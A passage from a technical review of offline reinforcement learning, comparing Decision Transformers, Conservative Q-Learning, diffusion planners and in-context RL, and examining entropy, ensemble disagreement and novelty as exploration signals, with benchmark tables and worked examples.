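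Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks don't reveal this problem, because Atari games and the D4RL walking robots are deterministic or nearly so. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in driving or conversation, where other people's behaviour is partly unpredictable.

### Where Decision Transformers do better

Value-based methods have weaknesses too. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) compared the Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning and plain imitation. They made a sparse version of the D4RL robot tasks, which normally give a reward at every step, by moving each run's total reward to its last step and leaving the states and actions unchanged. They also used Robomimic, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, with data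 from partly trained agents.

| Task and reward | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, reward at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| D4RL, reward at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robomimic, dense reward (% success) | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robomimic, sparse reward (% success) | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |

Moving the reward to the end of the run halved the score of Conservative Q-Learning, which has to pass the value of the final reward back one step at a time. It hardly affected the Decision Transformer, because the return-to-go attaches that reward to every step. The D4RL comparison may be somewhat unfair to Conservative Q-Learning, since value-based methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state, and a final reward that sums up the whole run does not. The Robomimic results do not have this problem.

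Bhargava and colleagues also tested the effect of randomness, but only by adding noise to the agents' actions during evaluation. Conservative Q-Learning was more robust when the noise was strong and the data was poor. The experiment could not reveal the error in the gambling example, because the training data came from deterministic tasks and contained no lucky outcomes.

The Decision Transformer's advantage may be achievable without a transformer or a target return. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) kept only the best 10 per cent of the runs in each sparse-reward D4RL dataset and trained a small network to imitate them. The network averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, scored higher on seven of the nine datasets, and trained in about a third of the time. Omori and colleagues argue that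 when the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go does little more than mark which runs were good.

The three-point gap is smaller than the typical spread between training runs, so it is weak evidence that filtering is better. But filtered imitation clearly does about as well as the Decision Transformer, and both score far higher than Conservative Q-Learning on these data. The Decision Transformer seems to learn something from the weaker trajectories, because it scored only 72.9 when Omori and colleagues trained it on the filtered data.

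### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

One repair changes the target return. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, estimate the highest return-to-go in the data for each state. They give the model this estimate as its target at every step, instead of subtracting rewards from an initial target.

In the three-run example, suppose a1 gave a reward of 3. A standard model with a target of 3 would take a1, reach M with a remaining target of 0, and take b1. The new method resets the target at M to 10, so the model takes b2 and gets a total reward of 13.

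With the original reward of 1 for a1, resetting the target is not enough, because the best recorded return from X is still the 2 from a2. Liu and colleagues therefore add a relabelling step. They work backwards through each run and replace a step's return label whenever the reward plus the best return-to-go from the next state is higher. The first step of the run through a1 is now labelled 1 + 10 = 11, and a model with the target 11 takes a1. They prove that in a deterministic environment with H steps, H − 1 passes of relabelling, which amount to dynamic programming, are enough to find the best policy the data cover.

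Their experiments used the version without relabelling. Across nine D4RL datasets, RvS averaged at most 58.2 with a fixed rule for setting the initial target, and 66.9 with the new targets. The Decision Transformer gained less, rising from 74.7 to 76.5. Adding a learned Q-function raised the average to 85.0. The Q-function helped more on a medium-sized AntMaze task, where the agent must stitch. The Decision Transformer scored 0 there, the new targets raised this to about 3, and the Q-function raised it to about 50. None of this solves the problem of luck, since the highest recorded return may also be the luckiest. Liu and colleagues call random environments an open problem for the whole approach.

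Diffusion planners have also gained from value functions. In results collected by An and Zhou (2026) in *DPDP*, the Decision Diffuser, which conditions on a return, averages 3.0 across four AntMaze datasets. Diffusion Veteran (DV), a newer planner, averages 83.2 on the same datasets. DV samples many plans, ranks them with a learned value function and executes the first action of the best one. The two planners differ in other ways too, but missing data cannot explain such a large gap, since both use the same datasets.

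Ranking by value creates its own problem, because the plan with the highest predicted value may be impossible to carry out. In a maze, it may pass through a wall. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, add a check called SAGE that works as follows:

1. A network learns from the offline data to predict a compressed description of the next state from the current state and action.
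2. When the planner proposes a set of plans, the program compares the first ten steps of each with the network's predictions. The average error is the plan's energy.
3. The program discards the fifth of the plans with the highest energy.
4. From the rest, it picks the plan with the highest value minus 0.1 times the energy.

SAGE raised DV's average from 81.6 to 84.5 on AntMaze and from 82.9 to 84.4 on the walking robots, without retraining the planner. The gain on simpler mazes was not statistically significant. SAGE's network learns only from offline transitions, so it may reject feasible plans whose moves are unlike any in that data.

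An and Zhou repair the inverse-dynamics model, which picks the action in planners that generate only states. If s′ is the planned next state, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this model assigns to an action as

p(a | s, s′) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · β(a | s).

The inverse-dynamics model also depends on the behaviour policy β. If two actions lead equally reliably to s′ and the recorded agents took the worse one nine times out of ten, the model will do the same. An and Zhou replace β with a policy trained to favour actions of high estimated value. They do this either by combining the models while the agent acts or by fine-tuning the inverse-dynamics model beforehand. The planner still chooses which states to reach, but the value function now influences which actions are used to reach them.

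Their version of DV improved from 81.2 to 85.7 on AntMaze with fine-tuning, and from 159.5 to 168.9 on the simpler mazes with the combined models. On the walking robots it improved only from 83.4 to 84.5, while the value-trained policy scored 88.8 without a planner. Planning apparently adds little when there is a reward at every step.

### Learning to explore from recorded exploration

All of these methods extract a policy for one task. A sequence model can also learn from its records how to explore. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, do this in three steps:

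1. They run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many different tasks and save each complete learning history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones.
2. They train a transformer to predict the next action in these histories. Its input spans several episodes and contains no target return.
3. They place the transformer in a new task with its weights frozen and its input empty. Its own actions and rewards then fill the input as it acts.

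The recorded agent keeps getting better, so to predict its next action the transformer has to infer both how good the agent is now and how it is about to improve. In Dark Room, one of the test environments, the agent has 20 steps per episode to find an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid, and only the reward reveals where the goal is. Across several such environments, the model improved from episode to episode without any change to its weights, and it needed fewer trials than the algorithm that had produced its training data.

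The improvement depends on what the records contain. When choosing among ten actions with unknown rewards, the same kind of model performed poorly if its training data consisted only of expert behaviour. An expert already knows which action is best, so its record contains no examples of discovering it. The length of the model's input also matters. D4RL's medium-replay datasets come from an agent that was still learning, but a Decision Transformer that reads 20 steps of a 1,000-step episode cannot detect improvement between episodes.

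The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to explore without imitating an algorithm that explores. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on many tasks to predict the best action, given a state and a set of recorded interactions of varied quality from the same task. In a test with five actions and noisy rewards, the model explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms.

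The model tries several actions because it is uncertain which is best. According to *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), the model implicitly infers which tasks fit the interactions so far, samples one of them, and takes the best action for that task. This is posterior sampling, a well-known exploration method, and Lee and colleagues prove that their model is equivalent to it under certain conditions.

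In the earlier example, A gives a reward of 0.3, B gives 0.5, and nobody has tried C. If C was the best action in a fifth of the training tasks that fit this record, the model tries C about a fifth of the time. Once a reward for C appears in its input, it can settle on B or C.

This method still depends on earlier exploration because it requires knowing the best action in every training task. When that action is unknown, Lee and colleagues suggest finding it by running a reinforcement learning algorithm on each task.

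*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) extends the idea to experiments that separate causes from correlations. A system trained only passively can run such experiments when it is later able to intervene, especially if its training data include explanations. The paper's settings make simplifying assumptions, and its authors still expect systems fine-tuned through their own actions to learn more robust strategies.

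*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) reports that collecting enough histories may take thousands of separate training runs, and that the ability to learn from context can fade as training continues. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, identifies the choice of histories as the critical design decision. Histories from weak or noisy agents may resemble real use more closely, but they make it harder for the model to learn what counts as an improvement. Long histories are also a problem because a transformer's computation grows with the square of its input length, and Laskin and colleagues had to train on excerpts. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) reports inconsistent or poor decisions in complex environments where the agent needs information from much earlier in its history.

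## What can entropy and other measures of uncertainty say about where to explore?

An agent that goes on learning online has a limited number of actions to spend, so its designer needs some rule for which ones it should try. Ajay and colleagues suggested the entropy of the state-sequence model as a guide. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

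H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has one bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, and a certain outcome has none.

Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the recorded agents went left and right equally often, and each road led to the same place every time it was taken. A model that imitates them takes each road with probability 1/2, so its choice has one bit of entropy, yet the agent would learn nothing new on either road. At a second fork, the recorded agents always went left. The model's choice there has zero entropy, although nobody knows where the right-hand road leads. An agent that explores where this entropy is highest would use its trials on the first fork, which it already understands.

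### Five signals

Researchers use at least five quantities to guide exploration:

- Policy entropy, the spread of the agent's choice of action in state s: −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), summed over the actions.
- Entropy of the states visited: −Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) is the share of its time that the policy spends in state s.
- Entropy of predicted state sequences: the average of −log p(s₁, …, s_H | s₀) over the futures that the model generates from the present state s₀.
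- Ensemble disagreement: (1/K) Σ ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖², where K models each predict the result of action a, and f̄ is their average prediction.
- Novelty relative to the dataset: in its simplest form −log μ(s, a), where μ(s, a) is the share of the dataset that consists of action a in state s.

At the fork, they give these values:

| Signal | Both roads recorded | Only the left road recorded | What it takes to compute |
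|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | 1 bit | 0 | one pass through the policy, if it outputs probabilities |
| Entropy of states visited | 1 bit | 0 | many episodes and an estimate of the state density |
| Entropy of predicted sequences | 1 bit | 0 | many generated futures and their probabilities |
| Disagreement about the right road | near 0 | usually high | several trained outcome models |
| Novelty of the right road | low | high | a density model fitted to the dataset |

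Designers normally use the entropy of visited states as an objective rather than as a guide to where to explore. Low entropy means the agent keeps visiting the same states, and a bonus of −log d(s) for each state draws it towards those it seldom visits.

Ajay and colleagues had in mind the entropy of predicted sequences, which depends on both how varied the recorded behaviour was and how random the world is. If a coin toss decides where the left road leads, the predicted futures will keep a bit of entropy no matter how many trips the dataset contains. The measure also can't be computed for a Decision Transformer, which doesn't predict states. A Trajectory Transformer gives a probability for every token, so adding up the logarithms is easy, but generating the futures is slow.

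### Splitting total uncertainty

A group of models can separate randomness from ignorance. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) sets out the standard decomposition. If K models give the predictions p₁ to p_K, with average p̄, then

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σ H(p_k) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models represents randomness in the world, which more data would not remove. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model. It is zero when the models agree and grows as they disagree, so it represents epistemic uncertainty.

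Suppose four models predict whether the right-hand road leads to the goal. If all four give a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of their average prediction, is one bit. Each model's own entropy is also one bit, so none of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. This is correct if a coin toss determines where the road leads. If the models instead predict 0, 1, 0 and 1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still one bit. But each model is certain, so the whole bit is epistemic, and a single trip would show which two models are wrong.

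*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) uses similar examples to argue that total uncertainty alone is not enough. It also points out that a single network has zero epistemic uncertainty by construction, because this uncertainty is measured as disagreement between networks. This is a problem for the proposal by Ajay and colleagues, since repeated sampling from one Decision Diffuser cannot show how much of its entropy comes from a lack of data.

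What the models predict also matters. Four models trained to imitate the always-left data would all predict "left" and show no disagreement. Disagreement helps only if the models predict what an action leads to and the program queries them about an action the policy would not normally take.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, built an exploration method on this idea. They trained five networks to predict the next state, each with different initial weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. They then rewarded the agent for going where the predictions varied most. In familiar places, the networks converge on the same prediction and the reward disappears.

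An older approach rewards the agent for prediction error, which fails when the world is random. If the next state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, every network eventually predicts 0.5. The disagreement is then zero, but the squared error is 0.25 on every trial, and an agent rewarded for error would watch the coin forever. Disagreement has another advantage for a planner: the program can compute it before the agent acts, because the formula does not contain the actual next state. (A designer can also use an ensemble of dynamics models to make the planner's reward estimates optimistic.)

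The variance formula can miss disagreements between models. Suppose one model predicts 0 with certainty and another predicts −1 or +1 with equal probability. Both predictions have a mean of 0, so the variance between their means is zero, even though the models predict different outcomes. The mutual information is one bit. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends mutual information for this reason.

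Neither version is fully reliable. An ensemble indicates where data are missing only if its members generalise differently there, which is not guaranteed. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an ensemble of Q-functions became overconfident on the Hopper expert and medium-expert datasets because the data were so narrow. An exploring agent would most need reliable uncertainty estimates in such cases. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) identifies numerous incoherencies in the entropy-based decomposition and questions whether total uncertainty should be split into a sum.

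The other drawback of disagreement is the compute it requires. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), separately trained networks still give the best uncertainty estimates, while ensembles that share weights need less compute but lose diversity. The survey lists as an open question whether anyone can counteract the collapse of epistemic uncertainty in large models without the compute of a full ensemble. The answer may determine whether disagreement is practical for large sequence models.

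### The case for entropy

Entropy is a poor map of what is unknown, but it is a cheap way to stop an agent from settling on one behaviour too early. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the approach behind Soft Actor-Critic, adds it to the reward. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [rₜ + α H(π(· | sₜ))],

where γ discounts later steps and α sets the price of predictability. For a given Q-function, the best policy under this objective makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). With α = 0.1, an action worth 0.5 and another worth 0.3 get probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent. The agent goes on trying the action that looks worse, and if its estimate was too low, the new data will correct it.

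Entropy-based exploration needs no extra network when the policy outputs probabilities. It also keeps exploration near plausible behaviour, since actions with very low estimated values get almost no probability. Sampling from a sequence model produces variations on recorded behaviour, which is much safer on a real robot than random motor commands. The Online Decision Transformer explores this way, with a constraint that keeps entropy from falling too low across whole sequences. Other methods use the variance of sampled actions to choose where to restart an episode.

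The weakness is that the 12 per cent would be the same whether the estimate of 0.3 came from one trial or a thousand.

In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) make entropy depend on the amount of data. In states that appear in the demonstrations, a policy trained by imitation gives zero probability to any action that was not demonstrated there. They prove that when demonstrations are few, such a policy may be impossible to improve by running it, because it never takes the actions it would need to learn from. Adding uniform noise solves this but makes the policy worse in states where the demonstrations were plentiful and precise. To keep the policy as good as plain imitation, the noise must shrink as the dataset grows, which also reduces the chance of sampling a missing action.

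Their alternative asks what the demonstrator might plausibly have done. If the data contain n visits to a state, n(a) of them with action a, and there are A possible actions, the posterior probability of the action is

(n(a) + 1) / (n + A).

This policy goes right with probability 1/12 after ten trips to the left, and with probability 1/1,002 after a thousand. The final policy mixes this one with plain imitation. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture performs as well as imitation, up to a constant factor, and covers the demonstrator's actions nearly as well as any policy of that quality can.

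The uncertainty here is about what the demonstrator tends to do. If the demonstrator has gone left at a fork a thousand times, we can be almost certain it will go left again, but we know nothing about the road on the right. The method therefore suits small sets of good demonstrations, where the missing actions are probably ones the demonstrator would also have taken, much better than large datasets from a mediocre agent.

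For robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues replace the counts with an ensemble. Each member learns to predict the demonstrator's action from a different random resampling of the data. They add noise to the recorded actions in proportion to the ensemble's disagreement and train a diffusion policy on the result. They then run the policy, train a Q-function on the outcomes, and let the robot choose the best of several sampled actions. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the success rates were as follows:

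| Pretraining | Before online data | After 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Imitation with uniform noise | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| Posterior behavioural cloning | 23.5% | 63.4% |

A further test suggests that the added entropy helped by giving the Q-function a wider range of actions to choose from, not by collecting more useful data. On a lifting task, Wagenmaker and colleagues varied separately which policy collected the data and which policy proposed the actions in the final test. With plain imitation in both roles, the robot succeeded 68.1 per cent of the time. When plain imitation collected the data and the posterior policy proposed the actions, success rose to 82.7 per cent, about the same as when the posterior policy did both (81.3). When the posterior policy collected the data and plain imitation proposed the actions, success fell to 29.4 per cent. The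 result covers only one task and one fine-tuning method, but it shows that a gain from a wider choice of actions can easily be mistaken for a gain from exploration.

### Why the entropy of a diffusion model needs approximation

For a policy that outputs a normal distribution, the entropy follows directly from the variance. A diffusion model outputs only samples. It starts from noise a_N and removes noise in N steps to reach an action a₀. Each step has a known probability density, but the same action can result from infinitely many paths, so its density is an integral over all of them:

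p(a₀) = ∫ p(a_N) p(a_{N−1} | a_N) ⋯ p(a₀ | a₁) da₁ ⋯ da_N.

The entropy is the average of −log p(a₀), and nobody can compute p(a₀) exactly for a realistic network. For the Decision Diffuser, a sequence of states replaces a₀.

Celik, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DIME*, use a lower bound. During training, a diffusion model comes with a known process q that adds noise to clean examples. The bound replaces the unknown distribution over the paths that lead to an action with this known process:

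H(a₀) ≥ E[log q(a₁, …, a_N | a₀) − log p(a₀, …, a_N)].

The lower bound on entropy is exact if denoising perfectly reverses the addition of noise. Raising the bound raises the guaranteed minimum entropy, which is enough for a maximum-entropy objective. Celik and colleagues' method outperformed the other diffusion methods on all 13 difficult control tasks and the best methods with normally distributed policies on ten. The bound is less suitable as a guide to where to explore, because a low value in some state may mean either low entropy or a loose bound.

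Other approximations have their own drawbacks. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* (2025) starts from an exact formula for the density, but the formula contains two divergent integrals whose difference is finite, so the method integrates numerically. Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, note that this method has to generate and evaluate 500 actions per state. They also describe a method that fits a mixture of normal distributions to sampled actions and approximates the mixture's entropy. Their own algorithm avoids computing the density by using the gradient of the Q-function to train the denoising network directly towards the policy proportional to exp(Q/α). It takes about as long to train as fast methods with simple policies.

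The entropy of generated plans also depends on the sampling settings. The Decision Diffuser samples with reduced noise and strong return guidance, which usually make its plans less varied without changing what the network has learned. Anyone using the entropy of its plans to measure uncertainty would have to choose the sampling settings first.

### Maximising entropy inside a pretrained model

De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models*, fine-tune a diffusion model so that its samples have as much entropy as possible. If q is the density of the pretrained model and p that of the new one, a fine-tuning step maximises

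E_p[−log q(x)] − α KL(p ‖ q).

The first term rewards samples that the pretrained model rarely produces. The KL divergence, which measures how far p departs from q, penalises moving away from the old model.

Computing q(x) would require the integral over paths, but fine-tuning needs only the gradient of the reward, −∇ log q(x). A diffusion network already estimates ∇ log q(x), known as the score, to remove noise, so the method gets its exploration signal from the existing network. De Santi and colleagues repeat the fine-tuning step several times because each one is approximate, and they prove that the procedure converges to the maximum-entropy distribution under assumptions about the size of the errors.

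The exact solution to the objective is p proportional to q^(1 − 1/α) wherever q is above zero. Suppose the pretrained model goes left 90 per cent of the time and right 10 per cent. With α = 2, the new model goes right 25 per cent of the time, and with α = 1 it goes right half the time. If the pretrained model never goes right, the new model never does either, for any α, because the KL divergence would otherwise be infinite.

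De Santi and colleagues include this limit in the problem definition by requiring the new distribution to lie within the pretrained model's support, the set of samples it can produce. The support can be larger than the dataset. For example, a planner may generate rare routes that join parts of recorded trips, and this kind of fine-tuning would make those routes common. It can therefore spread exploration over everything the model can already generate, but it can't add actions outside that set.

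The tests involved images and no control tasks. De Santi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on the prompt "A creative architecture." After three rounds, the images were more complex and further from the original model's usual output, but a standard measure of how well they matched the prompt fell from 22.3 to 19.9. The density of such images is intractable, so the researchers had to use a proxy to measure the change in entropy.

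In a follow-up, *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data*, De Santi, Protopapas and colleagues (2026) note that a pretrained model doesn't reliably separate valid samples from invalid ones where training data is sparse, so its rare samples may be novel or invalid. They add a verifier, an outside program that rejects invalid samples, and alternate between spreading the model's distribution and pulling it back to what the verifier accepts. In a two-dimensional test with a perfect verifier, the 2025 method reached an entropy of 2.17, but only 73 per cent of its samples were valid. The new method reached 1.97 with 99 per cent valid. For small molecules, they used a partial verifier that only rejects atoms that are too close together. The new method raised a diversity score from 89 to 100 and kept 81 per cent of the molecules valid, while a method without the verifier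 reached a score of 103 with 69 per cent valid.

For a planner, the environment can act as the verifier, since the agent can carry out a plan and see whether it works. Each check requires a trial, so the agent still has to choose which plans are worth trying.

### Planning towards unfamiliar transitions

None of the five signals measures how useful it would be to resolve the uncertainty. As with the untried action C, that depends on the chance of a good result and on how many actions the agent has left to benefit from it. A real environment contains far more unfamiliar actions than an agent can try, and most of them are useless.

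In *Planning to Go Out-of-Distribution in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), McInroe, Jelley and colleagues therefore look for data that are both new and likely to be near high rewards. They first examine two common exploration methods and find problems with each when the agent starts from offline training.

An intrinsic reward is a bonus for unfamiliar states that the designer multiplies by a weight λ and adds to the real reward. McInroe and colleagues used Random Network Distillation (RND), in which one network learns to reproduce the output of another, fixed network with random weights. The bonus is the first network's error, which is large in states the agent has rarely seen. During offline training, the agent had learned values for the real reward alone. When λ was large, the sudden change of reward destroyed what it had learned, and performance dropped sharply at the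 start of fine-tuning. When λ was small on HalfCheetah, the agent did about as well as with no bonus. McInroe and colleagues propose training two agents, one that collects data with the bonus and another that learns from those data with the real reward only.

The other method is the upper confidence bound, which picks the action with the highest

Q_mean(s, a) + λ Q_std(s, a),

the average estimate of an ensemble plus a multiple of its spread. It considers only the immediate action, and it leaves open which ensemble to use. McInroe and colleagues trained ensembles of reward models, Q-functions, dynamics models and policies on poor data, and had each ensemble rank 2,500 expert transitions by uncertainty. On HalfCheetah, the rankings of the Q-functions and the dynamics models had a correlation of 0.55. On Hopper it was −0.57. The transitions that one ensemble marked as most uncertain thus tended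 to be those on which the other was most confident. "Explore where the models disagree" is an incomplete instruction until someone specifies the models.

Their own method, PTGOOD, measures novelty relative to the offline dataset. An encoder e turns a state and action into a short code z, and a mixture of normal distributions m describes how common each code is in the dataset. The novelty of the pair, which they call its rate, is

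R(s, a) = log e(z | s, a) − log m(z).

The rate is high when the code fits the pair well but is rare in the dataset. The planner uses it as follows:

1. From the current state, it samples several actions from the policy and adds a little random noise to each.
2. A learned dynamics model predicts the next state for each action, and the planner samples again from there, building a tree several steps deep.
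3. It adds up the rates along the branches and executes the first action of the branch with the highest sum.
4. The agent stores the real transition, and the policy trains on the offline and online data together, with the original reward.

The small amount of noise keeps the search close to the current policy, where McInroe and colleagues expect higher rewards as the policy improves. Too little noise reduced returns slightly, and too much made the search almost random and reduced returns sharply.

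They tested PTGOOD on seven datasets from random or partly trained agents, with 50,000 online steps and five training runs each. These are the average returns on four of them, on each robot's own scale:

| Exploration method | HalfCheetah, random | Hopper, random | Ant, medium-replay | Humanoid, medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGOOD | 8,867 | 3,246 | 5,866 | 15,050 |
| Sampling from the policy | 7,434 | 1,576 | 4,973 | 11,706 |
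| RND with two agents | 6,782 | 1,818 | 4,836 | 1,954 |
| Upper bound, Q-functions | 7,300 | 2,037 | 5,328 | 13,183 |
| Upper bound, dynamics models | 8,170 | 2,251 | 4,509 | 12,079 |

PTGOOD had the highest average on all seven datasets, and the lead was statistically significant on five. Cal-QL, which fine-tunes a conservative offline method, learned almost nothing from the random datasets, even when McInroe and colleagues extended its training to two million steps.

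The row "sampling from the policy" is the closest test of policy entropy here, because the underlying algorithm was a form of Soft Actor-Critic. Sampling from the policy did better than RND on five of the seven datasets and worse than each upper-bound method on six. So entropy was a reasonable default, and several more elaborate signals improved on it little or not at all. The table does not show that novelty is a better signal than disagreement, because PTGOOD also looks several steps ahead and the upper-bound methods do not. McInroe and colleagues also chose datasets on which offline training could not find the best policy, which favours methods that explore.

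More recently, *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) tested a bonus that rewards an agent for reaching states where its actions strongly influence what happens next. This influence is not a measure of uncertainty. At the fork with two known roads, it is one bit, the same as the policy entropy, although there is nothing left to learn. Adding the bonus to CRL, a method that learns to reach goals, still sped up learning and improved final performance on five datasets of block-moving and maze tasks. Adding it to SUPE, an exploration method that reuses skills from earlier data, also sped up learning on block-moving and AntMaze tasks. States with many options are probably good places to start exploring from, even when the options are familiar.

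## Does online fine-tuning work if the model only imitates its own rollouts?

Ajay and colleagues cited *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) when they suggested entropy as a guide to exploration. Zheng and colleagues let a Decision Transformer collect its own episodes and kept training it to predict the actions in them. The method doesn't estimate the value of an action, so improvement has to come from episodes that happen to turn out better than earlier ones, and from how the model responds to a high target return.

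### How the Online Decision Transformer learns

The original Decision Transformer outputs a single action for each situation, so it would explore very little online. Zheng and colleagues replaced that action with a normal distribution. For each dimension of the action, such as the torque on one joint, the network outputs a mean and a variance. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions, averaged over excerpts of K = 20 steps:

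J = −(1/K) Σ log π(aₖ | recent states and returns-to-go).

The whole procedure works as follows:

1. The model trains on the offline dataset for 5,000 to 10,000 updates.
2. The program fills a buffer with whole trajectories, taking those with the highest returns in the dataset. The buffer holds 1,000 trajectories for the walking robots.
3. The model acts for one full episode, with every action sampled from its distribution. The initial target is twice the expert's return, or 7,200 for Hopper.
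4. The new episode goes into the buffer and the oldest one drops out.
5. The program replaces the episode's returns-to-go with those it actually earned.
6. The model makes 300 updates on excerpts from the buffer, and the procedure returns to step 3.

For the final tests, Zheng and colleagues used the mean action, which usually gets a higher return than a sampled one, and set a lower target return (3,600 for Hopper).

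Step 5 is hindsight return relabelling. Suppose the target is 7,200 and the robot earns 2,000. Relabelling changes the target to 2,000, so the model learns the robot's actions as a way to earn 2,000 rather than as the right response to a target of 7,200. If a later episode earns 2,400, the model can also learn how the two episodes differ. But the next target is again 7,200, so the model has to extend the trend between 2,000 and 2,400 far beyond anything in the buffer.

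The exact target return mattered little. Setting it at the expert's return gave similar results on all ten datasets, while much higher targets slightly reduced the return achieved and made it more variable. Targets that followed the returns already in the buffer gave worse results.

On Hopper, the target also lost most of its influence during fine-tuning. The pretrained model achieved higher returns when given higher targets, up to a threshold. After fine-tuning, that threshold was very low, and the model's return was about the same for most targets. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had concentrated on a single policy. If so, changing the target no longer varies the model's behaviour much, and new behaviour has to come from the noise in the actions.

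### How much variation the entropy floor allows

To keep that noise from disappearing, Zheng and colleagues set a lower limit β on the policy's average entropy H over the K steps. The network minimises J − λH, where λ is a dual variable, a weight adjusted during training to enforce the limit. λ rises when the entropy is below β, so that entropy counts for more, and falls when the entropy is above β, though never below zero.

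Soft Actor-Critic also has an entropy floor, but it applies at every step, while the floor here applies to the average across steps. With a floor of −3, a policy whose entropy is −1 at one step and −5 at the next violates the Soft Actor-Critic constraint but satisfies this one. The policy can therefore be precise at some steps and more random at others. However, nothing in the objective identifies the steps at which precision affects the reward. Widening the distribution reduces likelihood least where the actions in the buffer already vary, whether or not that variation is useful.

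The two methods also balance entropy against different things: Soft Actor-Critic against the expected return, and the Online Decision Transformer against accurate imitation.

The floor is set at minus the number of action dimensions. Hopper has three, so β is −3 nats, the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative if the distribution is narrow enough.) For a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in each of three dimensions,

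H = 3 × ½ ln(2πeσ²).

Setting H to −3 gives σ = √(e⁻³/2π), or about 0.09. Hopper's torques range from −1 to 1, so about 95 per cent of the samples in each dimension fall within 0.17 of the mean. A torque that is higher than the mean by 0.5 would occur about once in 100 million samples. (Squashing the distribution to keep it within the torque limits changes its width near those limits.)

The entropy constraint, which sets a minimum on the policy's entropy, produces local variation on what the model already does. This may be enough to improve a gait, especially since small deviations can add up over an episode, but it is unlikely to produce a very different one. Entropy can exceed that minimum, but then the spread in actions comes from the data, not the constraint.

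In the example run that Zheng and colleagues show for Hopper's medium dataset, the entropy stayed above the floor and λ fell to zero, which left plain imitation. On Walker2d, the entropy settled at the floor and λ settled between 0 and 1, whether it started at 1 or at 100. The objective still ends up as imitation in that case, because once the policy stops changing, the buffer eventually contains only the policy's own actions, and their average negative log-likelihood, J, equals the policy's entropy, H. Leaving relabelling aside, J − λH then becomes (1 − λ)J, which is the imitation loss multiplied by a positive constant.

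### When repeated imitation can improve a policy

A model that imitates only its own rollouts can learn to repeat a good action it found by chance, because each rollout is relabelled with the return it achieved. Suppose the untried action C from the earlier example gives a reward of 1, more than any recorded action. If the model samples C even once, the program labels that episode with a return of 1, and training on it teaches the model to choose C when the target return is 1.

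Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, analyse methods that repeatedly relabel and imitate their own episodes, including a simplified Online Decision Transformer. They prove that, with unlimited samples and a finite number of states and actions, the basic procedure converges to optimal behaviour in deterministic environments and comes close when there is very little randomness. When the environment is random, the procedure may not improve from one round to the next and may never reach the optimum.

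In the gambling example from Paster and colleagues, online imitation gradually corrects the error that luck caused. After offline training with a target of 1, the model chose the safe action two-thirds of the time and a gamble that loses on average one-third of the time. Suppose it now trains only on its own latest episodes. Half of its gambles failed, so among the episodes that earned 1, the safe action outnumbers the gamble by four to one. After another round, the ratio is eight to one. The average return rises from −0.17 to 0.30 and then to 0.61.

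The outcome is different if only a gamble can reach the target. Suppose a lottery gives a reward of 2 once in a hundred tries and otherwise nothing, while the safe action still gives 1. With a target of 2, every success in the buffer comes from the lottery, so the model learns to play it every time and averages 0.02. Setting the target at twice the expert's return makes this error more likely in random environments.

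The assumption of unlimited samples also hides how many attempts a first success can take. On the combination lock with 20 positions, every failed episode receives the same return, 0, however far the agent got. The model therefore has no example of a higher return to imitate until a random attempt opens the lock, which happens about once in a million attempts.
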